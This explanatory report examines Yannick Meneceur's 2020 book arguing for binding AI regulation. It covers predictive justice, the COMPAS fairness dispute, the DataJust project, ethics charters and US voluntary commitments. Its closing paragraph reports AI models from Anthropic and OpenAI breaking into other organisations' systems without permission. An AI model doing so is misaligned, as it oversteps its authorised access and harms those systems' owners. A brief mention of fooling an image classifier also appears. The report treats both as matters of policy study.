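# Yannick Meneceur's "L'intelligence artificielle en procès" (2020): its case for binding AI rules

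## The book, its author and its reception

*L'intelligence artificielle en procès* ("Artificial Intelligence on Trial") is a 450-page book by the French magistrate Yannick Meneceur about how the law should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Bruylant, a Belgian legal publisher, released it on 8 May 2020 in its series Macro droit - Micro droit. The subtitle, *Plaidoyer pour une réglementation internationale et européenne*, means "A Plea for International and European Regulation". When the book came out, Meneceur was on the staff of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that was studying a legal framework for AI.

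"L'intelligence artificielle en procès" argues that states should bring AI under binding rules, made at international and European level, with human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the standard. Meneceur begins by objecting that promoters present AI as a universal solution. Because they do, and because AI is already everywhere, he thinks it is urgent to examine its technical, political and legal sides.

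According to the blurb, the book covers the technical foundations, then the political problems, then possible legal answers, all in accessible language. Meneceur had used much the same plan before. *Les systèmes judiciaires européens à l'épreuve du développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), his study in a French law journal, first explains machine learning (building a model by finding statistical patterns in data instead of writing the rules by hand), then turns to the risks of applying it to court decisions, and ends with principles for its designers. The order matters to the argument because a reader who first accepts that the technology is a statistical method with known weaknesses can accept legal limits on it without believing anything about superhuman machines, which a footnote in the study sets aside as still entirely speculative. For the last step, he proposed an ethics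 in 2018 but argued for regulation in 2020. This report takes the details of his reasoning from his articles, credited by title and year, and not from the book.

The bookseller's record lists Garapon, Meneceur and Kleijssen as authors without specifying their roles. Meneceur was almost certainly the sole author of the main text. His CV at the Université de Strasbourg lists the book among his own works without a co-author, and the profile *Yannick Meneceur* on ActuIA, a French AI news site, calls it his first book. The other two probably wrote a preface or an afterword. This is an inference from the fact that booksellers' databases often list such contributors as authors.

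Their earlier links with Meneceur are easier to establish. Antoine Garapon co-wrote *Justice digitale* (2018), a critique of digital justice, with Jean Lassègue. Meneceur cited it that year for one of his sharpest warnings, that reducing legal interpretation to numbers would shut society inside equations designed by computer scientists. Garapon and Meneceur both contributed to Annales des Mines' *Les métiers du droit au défi du numérique* (2018), a journal issue on the legal professions and digital technology. Jan Kleijssen was a director at the Council of Europe, the organisation that might draft the treaty. A note in Meneceur's 2018 study cites an interview with Kleijssen, "The case for human-based regulation". The note concerns the Oviedo Convention, the Council's treaty on biomedicine, which people were already citing as a possible model for AI.

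### A magistrate at the Council of Europe

According to ActuIA, Meneceur qualified as an analyst at the regional institute of administration in Lille, a school for civil servants. As a magistrate he worked on criminal matters, including cybercrime and counterfeiting, and he later ran a large national IT project at the French justice ministry. His views on software in courts carry some weight because he had been responsible for delivering it. He was not a machine learning researcher, however, and his 2018 study relies on other people's research to explain how the models work.

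Meneceur first contributed to the Council of Europe's comparative analysis of European judicial systems, then moved into digital transformation and AI regulation there. He signed the October 2018 study as a policy adviser on secondment from the French judiciary and as an associate researcher at the Institut des Hautes Études sur la Justice, a French research institute on justice. According to a footnote in the study, his analysis is personal and does not commit the Council. By 2020 he was the Council's adviser on digital transformation and already lectured on digital law at the University of Strasbourg, according to the profile *Yannick Meneceur* by SEEDIG, a regional forum on internet governance. In 2021 he headed the Council's Digital Development Unit.

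Meneceur was therefore arguing for a course that his employer was already pursuing. In 2019 the Council of Europe had set up an ad hoc committee on AI, known as CAHAI, to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. When the book won a prize in 2021, his department published *Yannick Meneceur receives the Cercle Montesquieu 2021 Award* (2021), which congratulates him on his "tireless commitment" to a legal framework for AI and calls the award an important endorsement of the Council's own efforts to regulate digital technologies. Because the Council treated praise for the book as praise for its own policy, the notice is weak evidence of the book's merits. Meneceur had a close view of how an intergovernmental body works on such questions, which most academic lawyers lack, but he also had good reason to favour the Council's approach.

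Other lawyers came to treat Meneceur as a guide to the Council of Europe's thinking. The collection *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), edited by Castets-Renard and Eynard, includes his chapter on the Council's perspective on human rights, digital technology and AI. The chapter begins with the Council's experience of regulating technology.

He has since returned to the French justice system as an inspector, and he teaches part-time at Strasbourg as an associate lecturer. His Université de Strasbourg CV also lists an unfinished doctoral thesis at Paris-Saclay on the international and European regulation of AI, the same subject as the book. His second book, on generative AI and the legal professions, came out in November 2024. His profile on Cairn.info, a French-language journal platform, lists a 2025 article whose subtitle includes the phrase "ambitions of an approximation industry",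 so he seems to have kept his doubts about the technology after his years in Strasbourg's institutions.

### Two European organisations and two kinds of rule

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though the two share a flag and people often confuse them, even within Europe. It dates from 1949 and has 46 member states, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. It had 47 when the book came out, but Russia left in 2022. Its main legal instrument is the treaty, and its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which a court in Strasbourg applies. The Council of Europe cannot legislate for its members, and a treaty drafted there binds a state only once that state has ratified it.

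The European Union, whose 27 member states all belong to the Council of Europe, can make law itself. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass it again, and can impose duties and fines on companies. The "international and European" regulation in the book's subtitle therefore covers both treaties and EU law. A treaty can reach more countries, including some outside Europe, but any government may decline to join. Germany and the United Kingdom, for example, never signed the Oviedo Convention. Member states have no such choice about an EU regulation, but it applies only to the Union's own market and the firms that want to do business there.

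Binding rules are laws that states or companies must obey, such as a ratified treaty, an EU regulation or a national statute. Soft law means public guidelines, recommendations and declarations that carry no legal penalty. A government that ignores a recommendation may be embarrassed, but nobody can take it to court for that alone.

The choice between binding rules and soft law is the central dispute of the book, and Meneceur had set out both sides in 2018. He reported the objection that soft law constrains nobody and amounts to an admission that the state has failed to guarantee rights. On that view, only the strongest instruments, such as international conventions, constitutions and national laws, can be effective. He thought such instruments would probably come, but he also gave a reason not to rush. Weaker texts could serve as "laboratories" in which lawmakers gradually learn what is essential,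 and could feed a public debate that leads to better statutes. He warned that digital laws made in haste tend to be of little consequence.

The two positions are compatible if soft law is a stage on the way to a statute or a treaty, but not if governments and companies are content to stop at soft law. A supporter of binding rules therefore has to say when the experimenting should end. The titles of Meneceur's publications suggest his answer. In the title of a 2018 book chapter, he called a European ethics charter for AI indispensable. By May 2021, he was using a title to argue that trust in AI in the justice system would come from international regulation.

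In spring 2020 no treaty or EU regulation dealt specifically with AI, but more general laws already applied to it. The European Convention on Human Rights protected fair trial and private life and prohibited discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights, whatever tool a public authority used. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in application since 2018, restricted decisions with legal effects made solely by computer. Rules specific to AI existed only as soft law and company promises. Meneceur's own draft principles of 2018 had drawn on the Toronto and Montreal declarations, a report by the French data protection authority and Google's seven principles, none of which a court could enforce as law.

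The book called for new binding rules, to which one could object that existing law was enough or that it was too early to write more. Governments eventually accepted neither objection. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In March of that year, a Council of Europe committee finalised the Framework Convention on AI, which the organisation's Secretary General called a "first-of-a-kind treaty", Agence Europe reported.

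### Reception

Four weeks after publication, on 4 June 2020, the Librairie Kléber, a bookshop in Strasbourg, hosted a discussion of the book's subject. ActuIA's *What regulation for artificial intelligence?* (2020) lists the speakers and topics. Franck Macrez of CEIPI, the University of Strasbourg's centre for intellectual property, moderated. The only guest besides Meneceur was Clementina Barbaro, co-secretary of CAHAI, so both speakers worked for the organisation that was considering a legal framework. The programme covered whether government by numbers was leading towards a "State of the algorithms", the uses of AI in justice, policing, health and education, and finally how to regulate those uses while respecting the rule of law, democracy and human rights. It did not include the question of whether to regulate at all. Nobody on the panel represented a company that would have to comply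 or a government that preferred to wait.

"L'intelligence artificielle en procès" won the Cercle Montesquieu prize on 8 September 2021. The Cercle is a French association of legal directors, the lawyers who run companies' in-house legal departments. Since 1997 it has given an annual prize for works on business law or the management of legal departments. The 2020 winner was Dominique Legeais's book on blockchain and digital assets. The latest known winner, chosen by a jury of legal directors from among the Cercle's members, is a treatise on electronic contracts by Anne Danis-Fatôme and Jérôme Huet (Cercle Montesquieu, 2025). Meneceur's book is a slightly odd fit beside these because it argues for an international framework based on human rights. One plausible explanation is that legal directors have to prepare their firms for new rules, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act five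 months before the award. The Council of Europe notice of the award doesn't give the jury's reasons, so the prize shows that company lawyers valued the book but not whether its arguments are sound.

The book is also used in universities. The Université Paris Nanterre library includes the e-book in a reading list on AI and law, alongside works such as *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. At least one later doctoral thesis in law lists it in its bibliography, which indicates its relevance to the subject but not necessarily agreement with its argument.

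General web searches found no signed review of the book in law journals or in the French and Belgian press. The closest is a comment on a different text by Meneceur, his September 2020 article on DataJust, a data-processing scheme of the French justice ministry. Frédéric Rouvière, a legal theorist at Aix-Marseille, discussed that article in *L'intelligence artificielle au risque du mythe* (2020), together with pieces by two other lawyers, Xavier Henry and Valérie-Laure Benabou. He found it hard to let the three pass without comment because they reflected such intense debate and questioning about AI among lawyers.

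## The case that AI is oversold, tested against later systems

### The technical diagnosis

Meneceur's case against the promoters of AI starts with how the technology works. In his 2018 study, he argued that the excitement since 2010 came from machine learning algorithms getting better, above all at recognising images and sounds, and not from a discovery in basic research. The ideas behind the algorithms were old. He traced Bayesian inference, a way of estimating how likely an event is from similar past events, to 1763, and the first mathematical model of a neuron to 1943. He remarked that an artificial neuron resembles a biological one about as much as an aeroplane's wing resembles a bird's.

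The approach had changed. People had to write out the rules for expert systems, the previous generation of AI, whereas machine learning finds them in past cases. His example was the compensatory payment that a French court can order one spouse to make to the other after a divorce. A lawyer building an expert system would have to state how much a long marriage or a gap in wealth should add to the payment. With machine learning, a developer instead enters the facts of many past judgments (length of the marriage, jobs, difference in wealth, age, health) and the amount each court awarded, and the computer works out how the facts relate to the amounts. For a new couple, the model estimates the probability that a court will order a payment and the likely range of the amount.

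An analyst can also use the model to explore whether other factors, such as adultery or an excessive claim, seem to have influenced the judge. Meneceur thought the main weakness lay in this use. A model that links temperature to ice cream sales cannot show whether one shop sells more because of the heat or because its ice cream is good, so a person has to work that out. He thought this was fairly easy with things that can be measured physically. Correlations between words in judgments are much harder to interpret as cause and effect, because adultery may come up often in cases with low payments without having influenced any judge.

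He also mentioned in passing that models transferred badly to other tasks because they were so specialised, and that people could fool them by manipulating the input. For example, researchers got Google's image software to classify a 3D-printed turtle as a gun.

Meneceur connected these technical limits to politics through solutionism, the essayist Evgeny Morozov's word for the belief that technology can solve every social problem. He accused some technology entrepreneurs of treating the output of machine learning as a norm to follow, when it is an imperfect and slanted picture of reality. If courts in one region award lower divorce payments than courts elsewhere, a statistic that shows this may help to correct an injustice. But a tool that gives judges in the region an expected amount turns the disparity into a recommendation, and if they follow it, their next judgments will make the tool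 seem accurate. Meneceur did not object to the statistics themselves. He called estimating probabilities a very modest aim, harmless until public decision-makers started to build fantasies on it.

### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

His main example of harm is COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that judges in some US states consult when they decide on pre-trial detention or a sentence. It draws on a questionnaire with 137 entries about the person and their criminal record, none of which mentions race. The judge receives scores for the risk of reoffending and of violence over two years and, in detention cases, for the risk that the defendant will not appear in court.

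In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an analysis of nearly 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to Meneceur, the journalists found that only 61% of the predictions were correct and that the errors differed by race. Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high-risk scores more often than white defendants who did not, and white defendants who did reoffend had been rated low risk about twice as often as black defendants who did.

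Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the journalists had misread the data. It showed that the same share of people with high scores went on to reoffend whatever their race, but it did not let outsiders examine its method. Krishna Gummadi, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute in Saarbrücken, thought that both sides could be right because they had measured different things. ProPublica had measured what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by the score (the false positive rate), while Northpointe had measured what share of the people flagged went on to reoffend.

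An invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows the conflict. One group has a reoffending rate of 50% and the other 30%. In each group, the score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 300 | 180 |
| All people the score flags | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
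| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe said of its score. Yet a person in Group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one, which is ProPublica's complaint. The general relation is

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

where p is the group's reoffending rate, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c the share of reoffenders the score catches. If v and c are the same in both groups and p is not, the false positive rates have to differ.

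A designer can change which measure differs between the groups, but cannot make every measure equal unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score makes no mistakes. Lowering Group A's false positive rate to 17% while still catching 300 reoffenders would mean wrongly flagging only about 86 people. About 78% of flagged people in Group A would then reoffend, against 60% in Group B, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. Keeping both the false positive rate and the share of flagged people who reoffend equal across the groups would mean catching only about 26% of Group A's reoffenders, against 60% of Group B's.

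This weakens part of Meneceur's reading. He inferred that data such as place of residence had brought race in indirectly, and that COMPAS had influenced judges with discriminatory indicators. That may well have happened, but unequal error rates don't show it. The example above doesn't use addresses, and error rates don't measure what judges did with the scores. In a case brought by the defendant Eric Loomis, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had taken the view that the judge kept full discretion. In Meneceur's favour, the reoffending rates assumed in the example come in practice from police and court records, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the data are biased before anyone calculates a score.

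Meneceur wanted to take the choice between kinds of error away from private designers and give it to the law. He also thought the problem went beyond criminal cases. He suggested checking whether a model predicts different divorce payments for couples in the same position who live in different places, but he did not run this test.

### Predictive justice in France and the failure of DataJust

Predictive justice is the French label for software that uses past data to estimate the outcome of a case or the risk a person poses. In 2018 Meneceur found that European courts made little or no practical use of machine learning to analyse case law, though French companies such as Predictice and Case Law Analytics were already selling tools to lawyers. The French state made its own attempt with DataJust. Six weeks before Meneceur's book came out, the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars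 2020* (2020) gave the justice ministry two years to process personal data and develop an algorithm. The ministry wanted an indicative scale of compensation for personal injury to help victims and insurers settle and to give judges a reference.

Meneceur responded that September in "DataJust face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle". According to Rouvière, he warned that users stop checking a machine's information against their own experience. He also argued that AI works better in closed settings such as Go than in open ones such as law. He thought the hype was less and less able to hide how approximate the results were. He concluded that a moratorium on AI in the justice system would be reasonable, which goes further than the ethics he had proposed in 2018.

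Rouvière shared much of the scepticism about AI but was also sceptical of its critics. He noted that the sharpest attacks were aimed at projects rather than working tools, so the critics might be attacking something that did not exist. Promoters of AI relied on the myth that law is purely rational and deductive, and their opponents answered with other myths, such as the irreducible subjectivity of every human being. He also asked how anyone could know whether a machine could think like a lawyer, since lawyers have never agreed on what that means. This is a good objection to the contrast between Go and law. Lawyers spend much of their day searching, sorting and summarising, and the openness of law is a reason to expect AI to fail only at tasks that depend on that openness.

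DataJust soon tested the argument. On 30 December 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected a challenge to the decree by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. Two weeks later the ministry dropped the project anyway, according to a report in Acteurs Publics that ActuIA relayed. The data contained no first-instance judgments, and studying and preventing bias required too much work. Patrick Hetzel (2022), a member of parliament, asked what the project had cost and why the ministry apparently meant to keep data that the decree required it to delete. His question lapsed with the parliamentary term on 21 June 2022.

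The same day, the ministry's civil law directorate presented its own review. Its slides (Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, *DataJust*, 2022) describe a team in which six lawyers annotated judgments for a data scientist. For each judgment, the software had to find the victim's characteristics, the injuries, every type of loss, the sums claimed, offered and awarded, and the judge's reasons. Some judgments left out the victim's date of birth, and others compensated losses outside the standard French classification.

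A model that reads only the final award can undervalue an injury. If an injury is worth €100,000 and the victim is a quarter to blame, the court awards €75,000, and the model will learn that such injuries are worth €75,000. The team therefore decided to enter by hand the amounts victims would have received without a reduction for shared liability or for the loss of a chance. In its conclusions, the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau called substantial human supervision indispensable. There were too many details to extract and too few decisions to learn from, and the techniques of the time could not guarantee fully reliable results.

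That is the best evidence for Meneceur's diagnosis, because it comes from the institution that wanted the project to succeed. But it concerns the techniques of 2020 to 2022. Language models have since become much better at tasks like finding a clause about shared fault in a long judgment, though they would not have supplied the missing first-instance judgments.

Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues examined commercial legal tools between December 2020 and July 2024 for *Droit et intelligence artificielle* (2025), a study for the French public research institute on law and justice (IERDJ). They considered the word "predictive" misleading and preferred *prévisionnelle*, which is closer to "forecasting". The tools they describe either find relevant decisions, give statistics on comparable cases, or mathematically simulate a range of judges.

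Hyde and colleagues tested two products that gave statistics. In JurisData Analytics, from the publisher LexisNexis, people annotated the decisions and users searched by precise criteria. In LegalMetrics, from Lexbase, software annotated them and users narrowed down by theme. Both publishers were partners in the research. By the time the study came out, LegalMetrics no longer existed and LexisNexis was due to replace JurisData Analytics with Lexis+ AI, a generative product. Hyde and colleagues acknowledged that someone should repeat the work on the new generation of tools. The products Meneceur had criticised were disappearing from the market, but their makers were moving to a more capable kind of AI.

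### The diagnosis against generative AI

The claim that models are narrow has failed. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write and test software, produce new mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and draft a contract or a pleading. In France, legal technology companies sold their first generative services in mid-2023, less than a year after ChatGPT opened to the public. At least thirty offered them by December 2024, when the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, reported on the subject. In 2025 the Ministère de la Justice's working-group report *L'IA au service de la justice* proposed giving all magistrates and staff one assistant, running on a general-purpose language model, to extract information, summarise and draft. Such a tool was not feasible in 2018, when each task needed its own model.

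It was fair in 2018 to call human-level AI entirely speculative, but that description too is now out of date. Although whether today's models are comparable to human cognition depends on the definition used, the research is no longer speculative in the sense Meneceur meant.

Meneceur's history of the field holds up better than the lesson he seemed to draw from it. Language models still learn statistical patterns from data, using networks that descend from the artificial neuron of 1943. But one can infer little from this about what they can do, and the old principles gave no indication of how far performance would improve once developers had better designs, more data and far more computing power.

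The contrast between closed and open settings needs restating. Mathematics is hardly a closed game like Go, yet models now do original work in it. Results in both mathematics and software can be checked, since a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof and a program passes or fails its tests. No such check exists for whether a divorce payment was fair or whether a judge gave a witness's evidence its proper weight. For legal work, the lack of a check is probably a more lasting difficulty than the one Meneceur described in 2020.

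Meneceur's point about correlation still holds for the purpose he intended. Even if a language model can summarise a thousand divorce judgments well, a link between adultery and low payments does not prove that adultery influenced the judges. The point matters less for the uses the ministry now has in mind. A clerk who asks for a summary of a case file does not need a causal theory and can check the summary against the file.

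The arithmetic of the COMPAS example on bias applies to any score, whatever technology produces it. A better model would help, because the false positive rate falls towards zero in both groups as v approaches 100%, but below 100% the choice between kinds of error remains. The related worry, that people trust the machine too much, has if anything become more pressing with systems that write fluent prose. A French court of appeal (Cour d'appel, 2026) warned in its material on AI that people wrongly trust it more than a colleague because it shows no emotion, and that it sounds equally assured whether it is right or wrong. This is an instruction to users, not a measurement of their behaviour, but lawyers have already made the mistake of trusting AI too much. At a Paris forum in March 2025, covered in Lamy Liaisons' *Les 4 grands défis des professionnels du droit* (2025), the lawyer Aurélie Klein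 cited a law firm whose brief to a New York court relied on decisions invented by AI.

Legal reasoning is the hardest point to judge. In September 2025 a French advisory council on the ethics of relations between magistrates and lawyers issued an opinion on generative AI in legal practice. Vincent Fauchoux, a lawyer who summarised it, wrote that generative AI does not "reason" in a legal sense and only produces language, so reasoning and deciding remain exclusively human. This combines a claim about what AI can do with a claim about who answers for a decision. The first looks doubtful for models that can prove new theorems, but the second would hold even if the machine reasoned perfectly. Meneceur's 2018 principles rest on the second, since he wanted the judge to stay responsible and never to base a ruling solely on a system's proposal. A Council of Europe text on generative AI in courts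 likewise has headings on mandatory human oversight and on the non-binding nature of AI.

Evidence of benefits is also thin. Another Council of Europe document lists lower legal fees and shorter waits among the benefits AI could bring to people who go to court, but it presents them all only as possibilities. Some judges nonetheless already use generative AI in their work, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*. *Que restera-t-il bientôt des « vrais » juristes ?* (2026), an account of a June 2026 debate at a Paris law school, starts from the premise that discussion has moved on from the arrival of generative AI to its effects. The moratorium that Meneceur favoured in 2020 is now unlikely.

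### What changed in the 2024 book

In the subtitle of his second book, *IA générative et professionnels du droit* (2024), Meneceur invites lawyers to understand and take ownership of "la langue des probables", the language of the probable. His publisher, LexisNexis, quotes a passage from the book in *Anticipez les mutations du droit avec l'IA générative*, a brochure that also advertises Lexis+ AI. In that passage, he argues for using AI as little as the purpose allows, whether the system predicts, classifies or generates. His reasons are bias, energy consumption and the old danger of solutionism. He thinks lawyers should first ask why they want a generative tool at all, and only then look for the tasks where it adds most value.

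So he changed his recommendation more than his view of the problem. A moratorium would keep the technology out of the courts entirely until it was ready, whereas a rule of minimal and proportionate use would allow it for tasks that justify it. At the March 2025 forum he still dwelt on distrust, citing a survey in which only 31% of respondents were ready to trust AI, and on the Collingridge dilemma. Under that dilemma, people know too little about a new technology's effects to regulate it well, and once they know enough, it is too entrenched to change easily.

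Meneceur was also a member of the working group behind the justice ministry's 2025 plan, though he may not have agreed with every line. Haffide Boulakras, the magistrates' school official who wrote the foreword, sounds more impatient than Meneceur does in any of his articles. Boulakras thought even the word "modernisation" suggested too slow a pace for the opportunities available. But the plan comes close to Meneceur's 2018 position on predictive justice. Boulakras dismissed the question as hackneyed and saw no reason for the ministry to enter that field for now, except to demonstrate the limits of such tools and combat any harmful effects.

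## The case against self-regulation and ethics charters

By 2018 some of the largest technology companies were promising to restrain their own use of AI. In a study that year, Meneceur noted that Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft were promoting "ethics by design", the idea that engineers should build ethical limits into a system from the start. He asked whose ethics they meant. He thought any claim to self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules, immediately raised questions of legitimacy, relevance and effectiveness. He didn't elaborate on these questions there, but the rest of the study suggests what each means for a company that writes its own AI principles.

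Self-regulation raises the question of who has the right to decide. A company that promises to be fair can still decide in private which kind of error a risk score like COMPAS should avoid, a choice Meneceur wanted to leave to the law. Pouzet (2020), in *Les modes de régulation de l’intelligence artificielle par le droit européen*, quotes Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe, who argued a year earlier that a binding rule is legitimate because elected representatives vote on it. Defendants scored by COMPAS have no comparable say in a company's decisions, since they are neither its shareholders nor its customers.

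Meneceur also questioned whether ethical principles were relevant to the harm at hand. He thought a general ethics of AI watered down what was at stake in each field, and cited Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft's research laboratory, who had pointed out that engineering has no general ethics either. For example, a promise to benefit society doesn't settle whether a lawyer is at fault for ignoring a program's forecast. In his own draft, Meneceur proposed that nobody should be liable merely for departing from what the system suggested.

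A charter's effectiveness depends on what happens when a company breaks or changes its own rules. Meneceur remarked that what technology entrepreneurs said about ethics sometimes differed from what they did. Google, for example, had published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons, alongside the seven principles that Meneceur drew on. It removed the list in February 2025 without needing a regulator's approval. People can sometimes challenge public soft law in court. Pouzet notes that France's highest administrative court agreed in 2016 that it could hear such a challenge. This remedy does not extend to a company's own charter.

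### What the charters contained

An ethics charter is a published list of principles for AI that has no legal force. Companies, expert groups and public bodies all wrote them. Meneceur pointed to the Partnership on AI as one of the industry's efforts. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded this forum in 2016 to develop good practice, and it also admitted universities and charities.

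The Council of Europe adopted its own charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018, two months after Meneceur's study. It has five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. According to Planète Robots' *Une charte éthique de l’I.A. dans les systèmes judiciaires* (2019), the aim was to make the design and use of AI tools compatible with fundamental rights, and the Council's commission on the efficiency of justice recommended doing this through ethics by design. The charter does better than a company's principles on two of Meneceur's questions, because a public body wrote it and it concerns one field, but it is no more effective, since a court or a software seller can ignore it without penalty.

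The European Union followed in April 2019, when experts appointed by the Commission presented seven principles ranging from human oversight to accountability. Before the summer, they added 33 recommendations for EU institutions and governments. Lexing's *Une approche européenne de l'I.A. centrée sur l’éthique et l'humain* (2019) says the Union also had a commercial motive, because it expected high ethical standards to become a competitive advantage over China and the United States.

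By then the texts had begun to look alike. Gasparotti's *Les lignes directrices en matière d'éthique dans le domaine de l'intelligence artificielle* (2019) compared the EU guidelines with those the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued a month later, and found no significant difference. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets of AI principles or guidelines worldwide. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them, but no principle appeared in all.

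In *Lignes directrices sur l’éthique en matière d’IA*, a survey for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena (2020) found a clear consensus that AI should be "ethical" but a continuing dispute over what that meant and which requirements and technical standards followed from it. In *À propos de quelques documents internationaux relatifs à l’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), Yves Poullet, a Belgian specialist in technology law, thinks part of the trouble is that the charters mix up values with ways of protecting them. Transparency, for instance, isn't a value in itself, but it helps people detect discrimination. If a charter treats it as an end, a company can publish a readable brochure about its model, leave out the error rates and still claim to have complied.

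Poullet also gives the best indication of how the book treats this subject. He refers readers to Meneceur's "very critical" analysis of the movement for ethical frameworks, which starts at page 199, and to a nine-page appendix listing these frameworks. The book cites Rodrigo Ochigame's 2019 article "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'". In Poullet's reading, Ochigame argues that the talk of ethics serves to make controversial uses of AI acceptable and to lull the public into trust. Meneceur may not have accepted all of this criticism, but it is much harsher than anything in his 2018 study.

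### From shared ethics to binding rules

In 2018 Meneceur saw an urgent need for a shared ethical framework. He proposed six principles for software that learns from court decisions and called them exploratory.

Three of the principles protected people. Designers should neutralise bias in their data or warn users about it. Judges should remain responsible for their rulings, and a party who wanted a hearing before a judge should still get one. Nobody should use the data to build profiles that put pressure on judges, witnesses or parties. The other three principles governed design. Developers should assess the effect on rights in workshops with lawyers and social scientists. They should train models only on certified, unaltered judgments and keep a record of every step. They should also open their training data, publish error rates and submit to regular external audits by certified authorities.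 If nobody could fully explain a model, its makers should at least describe its logic in plain language so that a party could contest it in court.

Meneceur's programme was unusual for ethics in that much of it could hardly have worked without legislation. He tied the three principles on people to articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, which already bound states. Audits by certified authorities need somebody with the power to certify the auditors and, eventually, to make reluctant companies admit them. He suggested that national or European bodies, which he called "commissariats aux algorithmes", might do the checking.

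The word "regulation" soon became more prominent. In June 2019 Meneceur gave a presentation to the French national bar council, *Les enjeux numériques vu du Conseil de l’Europe* (Meneceur, 2019), with the subtitle "towards a regulation" of algorithms and AI. The first problems he listed were the dominance of commercial interests and the scattering of the applicable frameworks. Eleven months later he published a book arguing for binding rules.

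Meneceur already saw the "laboratories" of 2018 as preparation for stronger law, so the book reads more naturally as the next step of the same plan than as a reversal of his view of soft law. His opinion of charters written by public bodies and experts did change. In 2018 he aimed his three questions at companies, but by 2020, on Poullet's account, he was criticising the whole movement.

Two explanations fit the dates. One is that the charters had served their purpose as experiments, because dozens of them had settled on similar principles and lawmakers would have learned little from another. The other, less flattering, is that his employer set up a committee in September 2019 to study a legal framework, which made binding rules the institution's project as well as his.

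### The defence of voluntary rules

The best argument for voluntary rules is speed. The Council of Europe took four and a half years to go from appointing its committee to finishing the treaty text, and ChatGPT was released during that time. A company can adopt a rule in weeks and correct it if it works badly. Its engineers usually learn how a model fails before any legislator does. If a country's legislature is deadlocked, voluntary rules may also be the only ones available.

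Poullet accepts that ethics can serve as an alibi for refusing regulation, but he rejects Ochigame's charge. He expects courts to use recommendations and best practices when they decide what a careful developer should have done. A non-binding text could then help a victim win a negligence case. He also credits the ethics texts with widening the debate from individual freedoms to collective harms, such as damage to democracy or the environment, against which existing law is weaker.

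Meneceur had conceded part of this in 2018, when he warned against hasty digital laws. His answer on expertise was that only a tiny number of specialists can debate the science behind these tools. He took this as a reason to bring in outside auditors and other disciplines. That seems right at least where a technical setting, such as the threshold of a risk score, settles a question of justice.

The Council of Europe's committee gave a more general answer in its feasibility study of December 2020, which Poullet quotes. It said that self-regulation can become a way around mandatory rules when the interests of those who develop and sell a technology diverge from the interests of those it may harm. The committee still saw a use for soft law where these interests are closer and there is no substantive risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This test is more useful than a general preference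 for law. A company doesn't need a statute to make it stop its product from crashing, because customers would leave, but a defendant given a wrong risk score can't switch to another product.

None of this addresses legislative deadlock. A European treaty or regulation gives Americans limited help if Congress passes nothing, and the United States has tried the voluntary approach the longest.

### American commitments, from 2023 to the 2026 accord

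The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments on AI from 15 leading companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) describes these commitments as cornerstones of responsible innovation and presents President Biden's executive order on AI as built on them. Soft law was working as Meneceur had hoped, as a step toward firmer rules, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

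It is harder to establish whether the companies kept their word. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and most scored zero. A company with a low score may have done the work without disclosing it, which is plausible for security. But a promise is of little use to outsiders if they can't check it, and the spread in scores suggests that each company was free to decide how seriously to take the commitments.

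The second attempt is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duty, but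 Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The accord came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI had people to raise the alarm but too little reason to listen to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

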